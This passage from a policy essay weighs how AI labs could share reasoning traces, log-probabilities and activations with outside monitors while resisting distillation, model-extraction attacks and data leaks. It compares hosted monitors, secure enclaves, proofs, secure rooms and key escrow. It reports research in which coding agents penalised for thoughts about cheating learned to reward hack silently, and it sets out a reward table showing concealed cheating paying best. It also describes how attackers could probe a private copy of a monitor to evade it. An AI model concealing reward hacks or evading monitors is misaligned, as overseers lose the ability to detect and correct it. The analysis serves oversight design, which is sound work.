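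The accusations began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. OpenAI was already hiding the reasoning of its o1 model, but Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek might have trained on o1's answers anyway, and that OpenAI would find this hard to prove. Taipei Times (2026) reported that a year later OpenAI told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American labs, using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences.

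Anthropic published figures the same month. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use and vision; later, reasoning traces |
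| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total, and Anthropic does not list reasoning traces among MiniMax's targets. Much of what the copiers wanted was therefore code and tool calls, which hiding the reasoning does not protect because every paying customer receives them.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens in total. Google has separately reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning. But CNAS acknowledges that nobody has measured how much the copiers gained. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions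 of dollars. Chinese models do best in coding and science, which is equally consistent with their makers copying those skills or simply working hardest on them.

Some of the accused companies also make the models that outsiders can use for white-box research. Goodfire's study of reward hacking used Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 from Zhipu, which Anthropic also accuses.

### Does hiding the reasoning work?

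Anthropic tested how much copiers lose when they see only summaries of a model's reasoning. According to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With summarised reasoning, it solved 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer problems. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell what share of its gain summarising removed. The share would be a little over a quarter if the student started at 50 per cent, and more than four-fifths if it started at 70.

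O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports a similar finding from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. On coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the advantage lasts. Tests of these defences usually stop once the student has imitated the teacher, but a real copier would keep training. When Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning, data that anyone can easily get from current services improved students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI's result points the other way, perhaps because its students had only light reinforcement learning or because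 the tasks differed.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct an approximate trace. A lab that accepts this could withdraw its summaries too, instead of releasing the traces. They see more promise in defences that work on whole batches of queries, which would give a lab less reason to hide each individual trace. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, investigate rewriting traces so that they teach a student model less, but a monitor would then be reading altered evidence.

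*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have since fixed the weakness. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries customers got, so a monitor with only a summary was missing roughly four-fifths of the text. When the researchers gave Kimi K3 part of a recovered Claude trace to continue, its reasoning and answers shifted towards Claude's style. Other models, such as Inkling, showed no comparable shift. This is suggestive evidence that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had trained on Claude's output, but it doesn't show how much of that output Moonshot used or how it got it.

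In July, criminals and rivals willing to break OpenAI's terms of service could read reasoning that was unavailable to law-abiding customers' monitors. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the campaign had grown to 15,000 users by the time OpenAI shut it down on 28 July. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core cluster of the activity, but published no evidence for this.

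Secrecy still offers some protection. In OpenAI's internal tests, according to O'Shei, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attacks resembled the tests, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,640 traces from the older model and 32 from the newer one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. A lab can't undo a past leak, though, because a leaked trace can't be changed the way a stolen password can. Secrecy only makes copying slower and more expensive, and a lab that expects more from it may neglect its other defences.

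Some of the new defences also make outside monitoring harder. 许 reports that accounts opened after 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. OpenAI's interface now drops the reasoning that followed a message if the user edits it. AISI's test of Mythos 5 with a corrected memory relied on such edits, so an outsider with an ordinary new account would have trouble running that test on these models. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning. It puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent, but a monitor that regularly asks agents to explain their thinking may trigger the filter much more often than the average customer.

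### What log-probabilities give away

Labs have another reason to restrict log-probabilities, which is that they can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a model turns a list of d numbers, its final hidden layer, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If h is that list and W is a table of weights with one row for each token, the scores are

z = Wh.

A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden layer of 4,096 numbers. Each list of scores then has 100,000 entries, but the 4,096 numbers determine them all, so every list the model can produce lies in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

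Suppose a toy model has three tokens, with weights of 1, 2 and −1, and a hidden layer that is a single number, h. The scores are (1, 2, −1) when h is 1 and (3, 6, −3) when h is 3. Whatever the prompt, they lie on one line in three-dimensional space. If the hidden layer had two numbers, the scores would lie on a plane. Someone who collected enough lists of scores could count the dimensions and learn the width of the hidden layer.

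Log-probabilities carry the same information. Each is a score minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position:

log p(v) = z(v) − log Σᵤ exp z(u).

Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's removes the constant and leaves the difference between their scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined the two features to work out the other log-probabilities. For less than 20 dollars, they recovered all of W, up to a change of coordinates, for two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, and confirmed that the models' hidden layers were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated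 that recovering its W would cost under 2,000 dollars. They warned the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack required.

The leak was limited. A rival who knows W has only the last of the model's many layers and can't run the model. But knowing the width helps the rival estimate the model's size, and so what it costs to run, which a lab would prefer competitors not to know.

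A monitor needs far fewer log-probabilities than the 2024 attack did. To detect 4,096 dimensions, an observer has to obtain log-probabilities for at least 4,096 tokens at the same position. To measure how confident an agent was, a monitor needs only the log-probability of each token the agent wrote, and perhaps those of a few alternatives. With 20 tokens per position and no way to shift their scores, an observer can't distinguish a layer of 1,024 numbers from one of 4,096. So the attack is a poor reason to withhold the log-probabilities of an agent's tool calls, though it is a good reason to stop customers from reconstructing the full list. The copying argument also applies to tool-call log-probabilities, but OpenAI evidently tolerates that risk for the text of messages.

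Activations are more sensitive. The length of an activation vector directly reveals the layer's width, and someone copying the model can train another model to reproduce its activations. A lab has good reason not to send them to customers in bulk, but it could run a monitor's probe on its own servers and return the score.

### If customers could read the reasoning

Reasoning traces contain passages that would embarrass any company if they were published, such as a model considering whether to cheat or speculating that its user is lying. If customers could read them, some would complain. The lab's quickest remedy would be to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which could change the traces without changing the model's behavior.

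Suppose a lab trains a coding model on tasks like the failing test. Trying to fix the code makes the test pass in 40 per cent of attempts, while editing the expected total always makes it pass. The lab gives 1 point for a pass and deducts 0.7 if the trace mentions editing the total.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it in the trace | 0.3 |
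| Takes the shortcut and leaves it out of the trace | 1.0 |

Training pushes the model towards the highest reward, which here comes from cheating silently. Without the deduction, the model would probably still cheat, but hiding it would not increase the reward.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that penalising a coding agent for thoughts about cheating helped at first, but with enough training the agent kept cheating and hid its intent. Google found further evidence of this problem in a small experiment with Gemini, where the share of unmentioned reward hacks more than tripled when the grader could see the model's thoughts.

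The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses this argument in a January 2026 brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which shares its title with the research paper. The Forum declines to recommend that developers publish their models' reasoning, because developers who did so might feel pressure to "sanitize" it. The Forum's members have other reasons to welcome this position, but the evidence behind it is good.

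The brief objects to public disclosure, and giving raw traces only to monitors would avoid much of the problem. A monitoring firm bound by confidentiality can't post screenshots, and it doesn't need the traces to be polite. Customers can keep reading summaries, and a lab can make its summariser as tactful as it likes without changing the model's own reasoning.

Some pressure could return through the alerts. If one lab's agents set off three times as many alerts as a rival's, deployers will notice. The lab could reduce the number by improving its agents' behaviour or by making their traces less revealing, and customers would see fewer alerts either way. To prevent the second, the lab would have to keep monitors' verdicts out of its training rewards and repeat the published monitorability tests on each new model. The lab needs the same precautions for its own monitors. OpenAI already has models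 read the reasoning of its internal agents, so it evidently considers the risk manageable.

### Private data and dangerous detail

An agent's trace often repeats the material the agent is working on. The billing agent might write down customers' names, the amounts they owe and the database password. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 encrypted pieces of reasoning from 6,708 publicly shared agent sessions. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, including 62 keys to online services and 33 passwords. Elsewhere they give a total of 704 items, 64 of which did not appear in the visible part of the session.

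By the second count, 91 per cent of the sensitive items were also in text that anyone could read, so a tool log needs nearly as much protection as a trace. The other 64 items were only in the encrypted reasoning, which the people who posted those sessions couldn't read or redact. This is an argument against encrypting reasoning, because readable traces would have given them a chance to find sensitive items such as passwords before posting.

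Privacy gives a provider little reason to refuse the billing company's monitor. The data came from the billing company, which is responsible for it and already lets the monitor read the tool log. A cloud service may even promise its customers that the model's maker won't see their data. CNAS reports that Amazon's service guarantees that it does not share inputs and outputs with model providers. Such promises limit what a provider may do with its customers' traces, but they don't stop customers from sharing those traces themselves.

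Independent researchers who want to study thousands of companies' agents have a harder time justifying access, because those companies didn't hire them. They would need each company's consent or a reliable way to remove personal data, and even a careful search through millions of pages of reasoning will miss some of that data. A trace may also quote the provider's hidden instructions to the model, which the provider can reasonably treat as a trade secret.

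Traces can be dangerous as well as private. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting them can reveal information that the model withheld from its final answer. A model asked how to break into a piece of software might work out a method, recognise the danger and refuse, but its trace would still contain the method.

This matters most if the customer is the attacker, because a criminal could set up his own "monitor" and use it to read everything the model had refused to tell him. Vetting therefore has to cover whom a monitor reports to. On subjects such as biological weapons, the monitor may have to give the deployer a verdict without the reasoning behind it. The redacted copies of the Mythos 5 transcripts are a precedent for such partial access.

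### Secrecy and disclosure

Attackers could also study the monitors. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts to make an agent steal data, and every variation of the attack has the same chance of getting through. An attacker with a private copy of the monitor needs 20 attempts on average to find one that works, and nobody else sees the failures. Against the live monitor, those failures would probably get his account banned long before he succeeded.

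Security specialists have long argued about this. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two famous English locks in London, and the trade quarrelled over whether discussing their weaknesses helped owners or burglars. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, because a short key is easier to change than a system that an entire army uses. Engineers still cite him against "security through obscurity", which means relying on nobody finding out how a system works. Anthropic's threat team calls that approach "no longer viable" in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because AI helps attackers understand unfamiliar systems. However, the team is writing about computer networks, and Kerckhoffs's rule doesn't apply neatly to reasoning traces.

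The rule suits monitors well. Their makers can publish which signals a monitor reads and how often it fails, as GovAI has asked labs to do. They can keep the exact prompts, thresholds and test cases secret, and, like a key, these can be changed if someone steals them. A reasoning trace is more like the message that a cipher is meant to keep confidential, so a lab that guards its traces isn't relying on obscurity in Kerckhoffs's sense.

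In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire proposed a more flexible test in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. He argued that secrecy works best against a first attack, and less well once attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Distillers can do all of this. One network Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Disclosure is more useful if it lets defenders fix something, and outsiders did help the labs fix their protection of hidden reasoning. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a researcher named Green reported a weakness in May 2026, but providers at first didn't accept that it had security implications. OpenAI saw the first sign of the distillation campaign on 1 July. The campaign seems likely to have exploited the same weakness, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it did, an earlier fix might have prevented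 it.

Green, Carlini and Panfilov all told the companies about their findings, and Carlini and Panfilov waited for fixes before publishing in full. Much of the software industry has settled on this compromise between secrecy and disclosure. It depends on outsiders who know enough to find flaws, and a company that keeps them all away will learn about its flaws from attackers.

### What changes under a contract

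Most of these dangers come from readers whom a lab can't identify or sue. A lab knows who a monitoring firm is and can forbid it by contract to train models on what it reads. The table shows how strongly each reason counts against publishing the signals and against sharing them with such a firm. The last column lists what the lab gains commercially from withholding them.

| Reason | Open publication | Vetted monitor | Commercial gain for the lab |
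|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Strong | Moderate, because thieves could target the monitor | Keeps rivals further behind |
| Leak of the model's width | Strong for full lists of log-probabilities | Weak for the tokens an agent wrote | Conceals the model's size and cost |
| Training pressure | Strong | Moderate, through comparisons of alerts | Avoids embarrassment |
| Private data | Strong | Weak if the deployer hired the monitor, strong for uninvited researchers | Protects hidden instructions |
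| Dangerous detail | Strong | Moderate, and highest in biology and cyberattacks | Reduces liability |
| Evading monitors | Strong for prompts and thresholds, weak for error rates | Weak | Makes safety claims harder to check |

A lab's safety reason for withholding signals can be true even if the lab also gains commercially. According to 许, Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic by turning distillers away. Anthropic also complains that the industry's incentives usually favour doing nothing. CNAS argues instead that helping a competitor costs an American lab more than it earns from the traffic. On copying, then, a lab would choose the same policy for safety as for self-interest, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which one motivates it.

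The motives would be easier to tell apart if a lab refused a monitor that posed little risk, such as a firm that trains no models, keeps no traces and works only for the customer whose agents it watches. Few of the safety reasons would apply to such a firm, but the lab could still gain by refusing. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent did. A customer who can't read these tokens can't check the bill or show that a costly failure was the model's fault. A lab that sold its own monitoring service would also profit if outside monitors performed worse. Apple and Microsoft have faced similar suspicions when they cited security as a reason to keep competitors out.

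A monitor that stores traces creates a greater risk, even if it is honest, because the traces can be stolen. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, each with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Its monitor would accumulate 2 billion tokens, nearly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning data. With ten such customers, it would have about three times that estimate. Much of this data would cover coding with tools, which MiniMax used 13 million exchanges to get, although a copier would rather choose its own prompts. A thief could take it all in one break-in at a small firm whose security is probably worse than the lab's.

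## Can a monitor use a signal without holding it?

A break-in at a monitoring firm can't expose traces that the firm never stored. Labs have reason to avoid giving copies even to people they trust. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. A lab can instead run the outsider's monitor on its own machines, let the outsider read records on its premises, or lock records away until an incident.

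### Hosted monitors

A hosted monitor belongs to an outside party but runs on the provider's machines and returns only scores or alerts. For the billing company, it could work like this:

1. The monitoring firm writes the monitor, which may be a prompt for a language model, a text classifier or a probe.
2. The lab checks that the monitor can't send data out except through its score, then installs it.
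3. The billing agent works as usual, and the lab's servers pass its raw trace or activations to the monitor.
4. The lab sends the firm the score and the run's identification number. The trace stays on the lab's servers.
5. If the score is above the firm's threshold, the firm warns the billing company or tells its software to hold the agent's next tool call.

For activations, hosting makes sense even without any worry about secrecy, because there is so much data. If a model's hidden layer is 12,000 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, then one layer produces

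12,000 × 2 bytes = 24 KB per token,

or 24 GB for a million tokens. A probe that returns a four-byte score for each token produces 4 MB, which is 6,000 times less. The same sum works for a real model. Ong and colleagues, in *TOPLOC*, give 262 KB as the size of the vectors for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a hidden layer of 4,096 numbers.

This difference also makes theft easier to prevent. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends limiting the bandwidth of an evaluator's connection. At one megabit per second, the scores for a million tokens would take 32 seconds to send, while the activations would take more than two days.

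Reasoning traces are much smaller. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a million tokens of reasoning take up about 4 MB, the same as the per-token scores. A dishonest firm could write a "classifier" that scores each token with its number in the model's vocabulary, then convert the scores back into the trace. A lab that hosts monitors for traces should therefore return one rounded score per run or per step. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while a 20,000-token trace takes up about 640,000 bits.

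Probes can leak activations too. A linear probe's score reveals one weighted sum of the activations, so if a layer has 12,000 activations, a firm that ran 12,000 independent probes on the same token could solve for all of them. With ten probes it would learn very little. The lab would need to cap the number of probes and keep their weights on its own servers, since the number of weights in a probe reveals the width of the layer.

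Hosting makes it harder for the firm to check flags, because a reviewer needs more than a score such as 0.93. The monitor could also give a reason from a fixed list, such as "changed a test" or "hid a failure", or the lab could release the trace of a flagged run to a named reviewer.

### Checking the host

The main weakness of hosting is that the firm can't tell how a score was produced. The lab could run a cheaper monitor than the one it received, skip some runs, or score a cleaned-up version of the trace. Some hosting companies appear to make substitutions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced output that didn't match the published weights. Those companies probably wanted to save money, and the test isn't evidence that a frontier lab would tamper with a customer's monitor. But a lab has an extra motive to tamper when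 the monitor might flag misbehavior by the lab's own model.

Dropped records are the easiest problem to detect. The billing company knows how many requests it sent, and its bill shows how many reasoning tokens it paid for. If the lab has to return a score for every request, along with the number of tokens the monitor read, the company can check the totals against its own records.

To find out whether the monitor works, the deployer can plant test cases. It might give the agent a test that no honest repair can pass, wait for the agent to cheat, and see whether an alert arrives. If the lab skips a share f of runs and the monitor never misses a planted case, the chance that n planted cases all raise alerts is

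(1 − f)ⁿ.

A lab that skipped 5 per cent of runs would escape notice less than 5 per cent of the time with 60 planted cases. But real monitors miss some cases. If this one normally catches 90 per cent, skipping 5 per cent of runs lowers that to 85.5 per cent, and the firm would need about 300 planted cases to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck.

Planted cases also have to look like ordinary work. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that trains a weak model to pass the tests customers use to identify a strong one. A lab that recognised the firm's planted cases could likewise run the proper monitor only on those.

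Signed logs make it harder for the lab to change its account of a run later. When a run ends, the lab signs a hash of the trace, like the hashes that protect a tool log, and sends it to the firm. Later, an auditor picks some runs at random, visits the lab, recomputes the hashes from the stored traces and runs the monitor on them again. If the lab replaced a trace, the hash won't match, and if it used the wrong monitor, the scores will usually differ. The order matters because the lab has to commit to each trace before it learns which runs the auditor will choose.

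Small differences between processors can change a model's output, so the auditor needs to know how much variation is normal. *DiFR* (2025) accounts for this variation in generated text by replaying the output with the same random seed. It can detect from 300 tokens whether the host has compressed the model to four bits per weight, with an AUROC above 0.999. This check requires the model's weights, which the firm has if it built its monitor on an open-weight model.

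Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. If the lab signs a false trace, the log preserves it. Fingerprints of activations have a similar weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could write any text it liked and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. A lab could therefore invent an innocent trace, run it through the model and pass the audit. It would have to do this within seconds of each run and match the billed length, which is a much more elaborate fraud than skipping runs.

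### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use one without trusting each other. Adapted to a hosted monitor, the process is:

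1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the results.
3. The monitoring firm sends a fresh random number, which the signed report must include. This stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The firm compares the hashes with those of software that it, or someone it trusts, has inspected and built from the source code.
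5. If they match, the firm sends in its monitor and the lab sends in the traces, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the monitor and releases only the result that both sides agreed on.

The firm never sees the traces, and the lab can't tune its model to avoid the firm's prompts or thresholds because it never sees them. Both sides still have to trust that the hardware has no serious flaws and that the chip maker won't conspire with whoever runs the computer.

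An attestation also doesn't establish that the input was genuine. If the lab submits a doctored trace, the firm gets a valid attestation for a worthless score. To prevent this, the agent's model would have to run in an attested enclave and pass its trace directly to the monitor.

Google has tried enclaves on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilot in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with private prompts about harmful content. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. A much smaller trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK institute, used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, citing Nvidia's figures from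 2023, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

However, the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. The design is meant to let each side hide parts of its code if software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions with no network access. Gemini relied on too many proprietary components for this check, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and operated the cloud. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge the problems with the code and the attestation and plan to fix them.

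Enclaves are closer to ready for monitors than for the agents those monitors watch, because a small monitoring model fits on one processor, as Flash Lite did, while the largest models need many enclaves working together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring this kind of protection to the models they serve to customers. It says the gap between demonstrations and production systems is substantial, partly because companies don't know how to investigate an incident inside an enclave they can't inspect. Microsoft's Azure already has a service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt an enclave may run, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). A monitoring firm would want the same kind of list for its hosted monitor.

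In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on working agents. They ran an OpenClaw agent and its safety filter in an Amazon enclave, which made the filters and responses 25 to 38 per cent slower. Each attestation took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check, and the checks caught every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the attestation or the response. But one of the filters caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and attesting that it ran doesn't make it catch more. The agent's underlying model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the enclave, so the attestation didn't cover what happened there.

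### Proofs and encrypted computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab show mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran a particular computation. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but producing the proof is slow. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a system called FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token of Llama 4's output after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

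A monitor takes a long input and produces a short output, so one proof could cover a whole trace and the score. At the same rate per token of input, proving a 20,000-token trace would take about 19 minutes. This estimate is probably too low because, as *Sable* (2026) notes, the model's attention step is only a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens, and its share grows with length. At 19 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 runs would take about 32,000 hours of processor time. Proofs for a random 1 per cent would take about 320 hours, which a large deployer could manage.

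The compute required may fall quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a company's report of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

Systems that prove only random parts of a computation need less computing power but allow more cheating. At its default settings, Song's system would let a provider skip just under half of the work on every response. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the computation needed for a proof by a factor of 6.6. The system also doesn't yet cover separate classifiers, so a lab would have to register a hosted monitor as a model in its own right.

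*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a fingerprint of the whole computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network for inspection. A full proof for a comparison model, Llama-2-7B, took 388 seconds. But the revealed paths contain some of the model's weights and activations. If the monitor were an open-weight model, its weights would already be public, but its activations could still reveal something about the trace.

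With homomorphic encryption, the lab could compute on data that stays encrypted. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way on an input of 128 tokens. A typical agent's trace could be more than 150 times as long. Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data among several computers so that none of them has all of it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that the messages between them add a lot of overhead. Neither method is practical for monitoring frontier agents today.

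### Secure rooms

An investigator often has to read the trace itself. In a secure room, the lab can allow this without giving out a copy:

1. The lab and the outsider agree on the question, the records and what the readers may take away.
2. The lab vets the readers and gives them temporary accounts that expire automatically.
3. They work on the lab's computers, which block copying and log every file they open and every search they run.
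4. Lab staff check the readers' notes for trade secrets before the notes leave the building.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests admitting only some of the auditors, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

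The lab has to trust the readers not to pass on what they remember. The lab could also withhold relevant records, though the readers can test for this by sampling, as METR did with the Hugging Face transcripts. The session log shows the lab what the investigators suspect, so an independent party could keep the log and open it only if there were signs of a leak. The agreement should also limit the review of notes to listed secrets, or the lab could use the review to remove embarrassing findings.

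Many of METR's transcripts were longer than a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words and would take a person about 50 hours to read. A secure room therefore needs AI as well as human readers. Brundage and colleagues propose using AI to analyse material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. If the lab's own model does this, the auditors depend on the lab again, so they should be able to bring in their own open-weight model.

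Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site work the most secure option, but they expect governments to resist visits by foreign evaluators for fear of espionage. No international body has the authority to inspect AI labs the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

### Samples, delays and escrow

A lab can also reduce the risk by releasing fewer traces. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, a random 1 per cent would contain 20 million tokens of reasoning instead of 2 billion. That is enough to study common behaviours, since one found in 5 per cent of runs would appear in about 50 of the 1,000 sampled. But if only 10 of the 100,000 runs involve serious misbehaviour, the sample has less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of them.

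A hosted monitor can better choose which traces to release. If it catches 9 of the 10 bad runs and raises about 100 false alarms, the lab could release only the 109 or so flagged traces, about 0.1 per cent of the text. The firm, not the lab, should also choose a small random sample to check for misbehaviour the monitor missed.

Delaying access also protects the lab, because a trace from a six-month-old model is worth less to a company trying to catch up with the newest one. Researchers can often wait that long, but a deployer can't.

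Under an escrow arrangement, the lab seals the record of every run, and nobody reads it unless something goes wrong. Labs already do part of this when they return encrypted reasoning to customers, who then hold a copy that the lab can't change or delete. But only the lab has the key, and it could lose the key or refuse to use it.

The lab could instead split the key among three parties. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the lab picks a random number a and computes points on the line

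f(x) = K + ax,

where K is the key. Suppose K is 7 and a is 5. The lab keeps f(1) = 12, the deployer gets f(2) = 17, and an independent trustee gets f(3) = 22. Any two of them can work out where the line starts. The lab and the deployer, for example, would compute 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. One point alone isn't enough, because lines with every possible starting value pass through it. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing at all.) The deployer and the trustee could then open a record after an incident without the lab's consent, but the deployer couldn't do it alone to copy the model.

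Escrow depends on the trustee's honesty and on the encryption holding for as long as the copies exist. Hidden reasoning was recovered from three providers' services earlier in 2026, which is a reason to set a date for destroying the copies. The lab could also seal a false record, so escrow needs the same random audits as a hosted monitor.

### RUSI's framework

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed public guide to matching access with safeguards. They consulted 39 experts in total, through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations. The workshops included evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier labs. Google supported the project.

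For each type of access, the framework rates the risk of harms such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure as high, medium or low. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, for example, while querying the model carries a medium one. The framework then lists technical, procedural and contractual controls, and whether the developer alone or both sides should be responsible for them. Its controls against theft include enclaves, rooms or systems that block exports, session logs, and a duty to destroy data afterwards.

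The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The table gives one set of ratings to final answers, log-probabilities, reasoning summaries and raw traces, as a single type of access, so a lab can't use it to decide how much riskier a trace is than a summary. The framework doesn't estimate how far each control reduces a risk. It is useful as a checklist for a contract with an evaluator, but it wasn't written for firms that watch a customer's agents all day.

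### Which designs are fast enough?

A live monitor has to produce a score before the agent's next action takes effect, which rules out most of these designs.

| Design | Typical delay | What leaves the lab | What the outsider must trust | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted probe | Under a second | Scores | The lab's choice of probe and input | Live monitoring |
| Hosted language model | Seconds | Scores and set reasons | The lab's choice of model and input | Live monitoring |
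| Hosted monitor in an enclave | Slightly longer | Scores with attestation | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the lab's input | Live monitoring, once labs support it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes or longer per run | Scores with proof | The lab's input | Spot checks |
| Secure room | Days | Checked notes | The lab's selection of records | Audits and investigations |
| Delayed or sampled release | Weeks or months | Some full traces | The way the sample was chosen | Research |
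| Escrow | Until an incident | Sealed records | The trustee and the lab's input | Investigations |

A hosted probe is best suited to an agent that acts quickly. When Reflection AI made its model wait for a probe to approve each token, the typical delay before the first token rose by only about a tenth of a second. In the failing-test example, the agent edited the test four minutes after opening the billing code, so even a slow language model would have had time to read the trace and pause the edit.

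The firm could check an enclave's attestation once instead of with every score. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave creates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation. If the enclave signed each score with the private key, the firm could confirm in milliseconds that the score came from the attested software.

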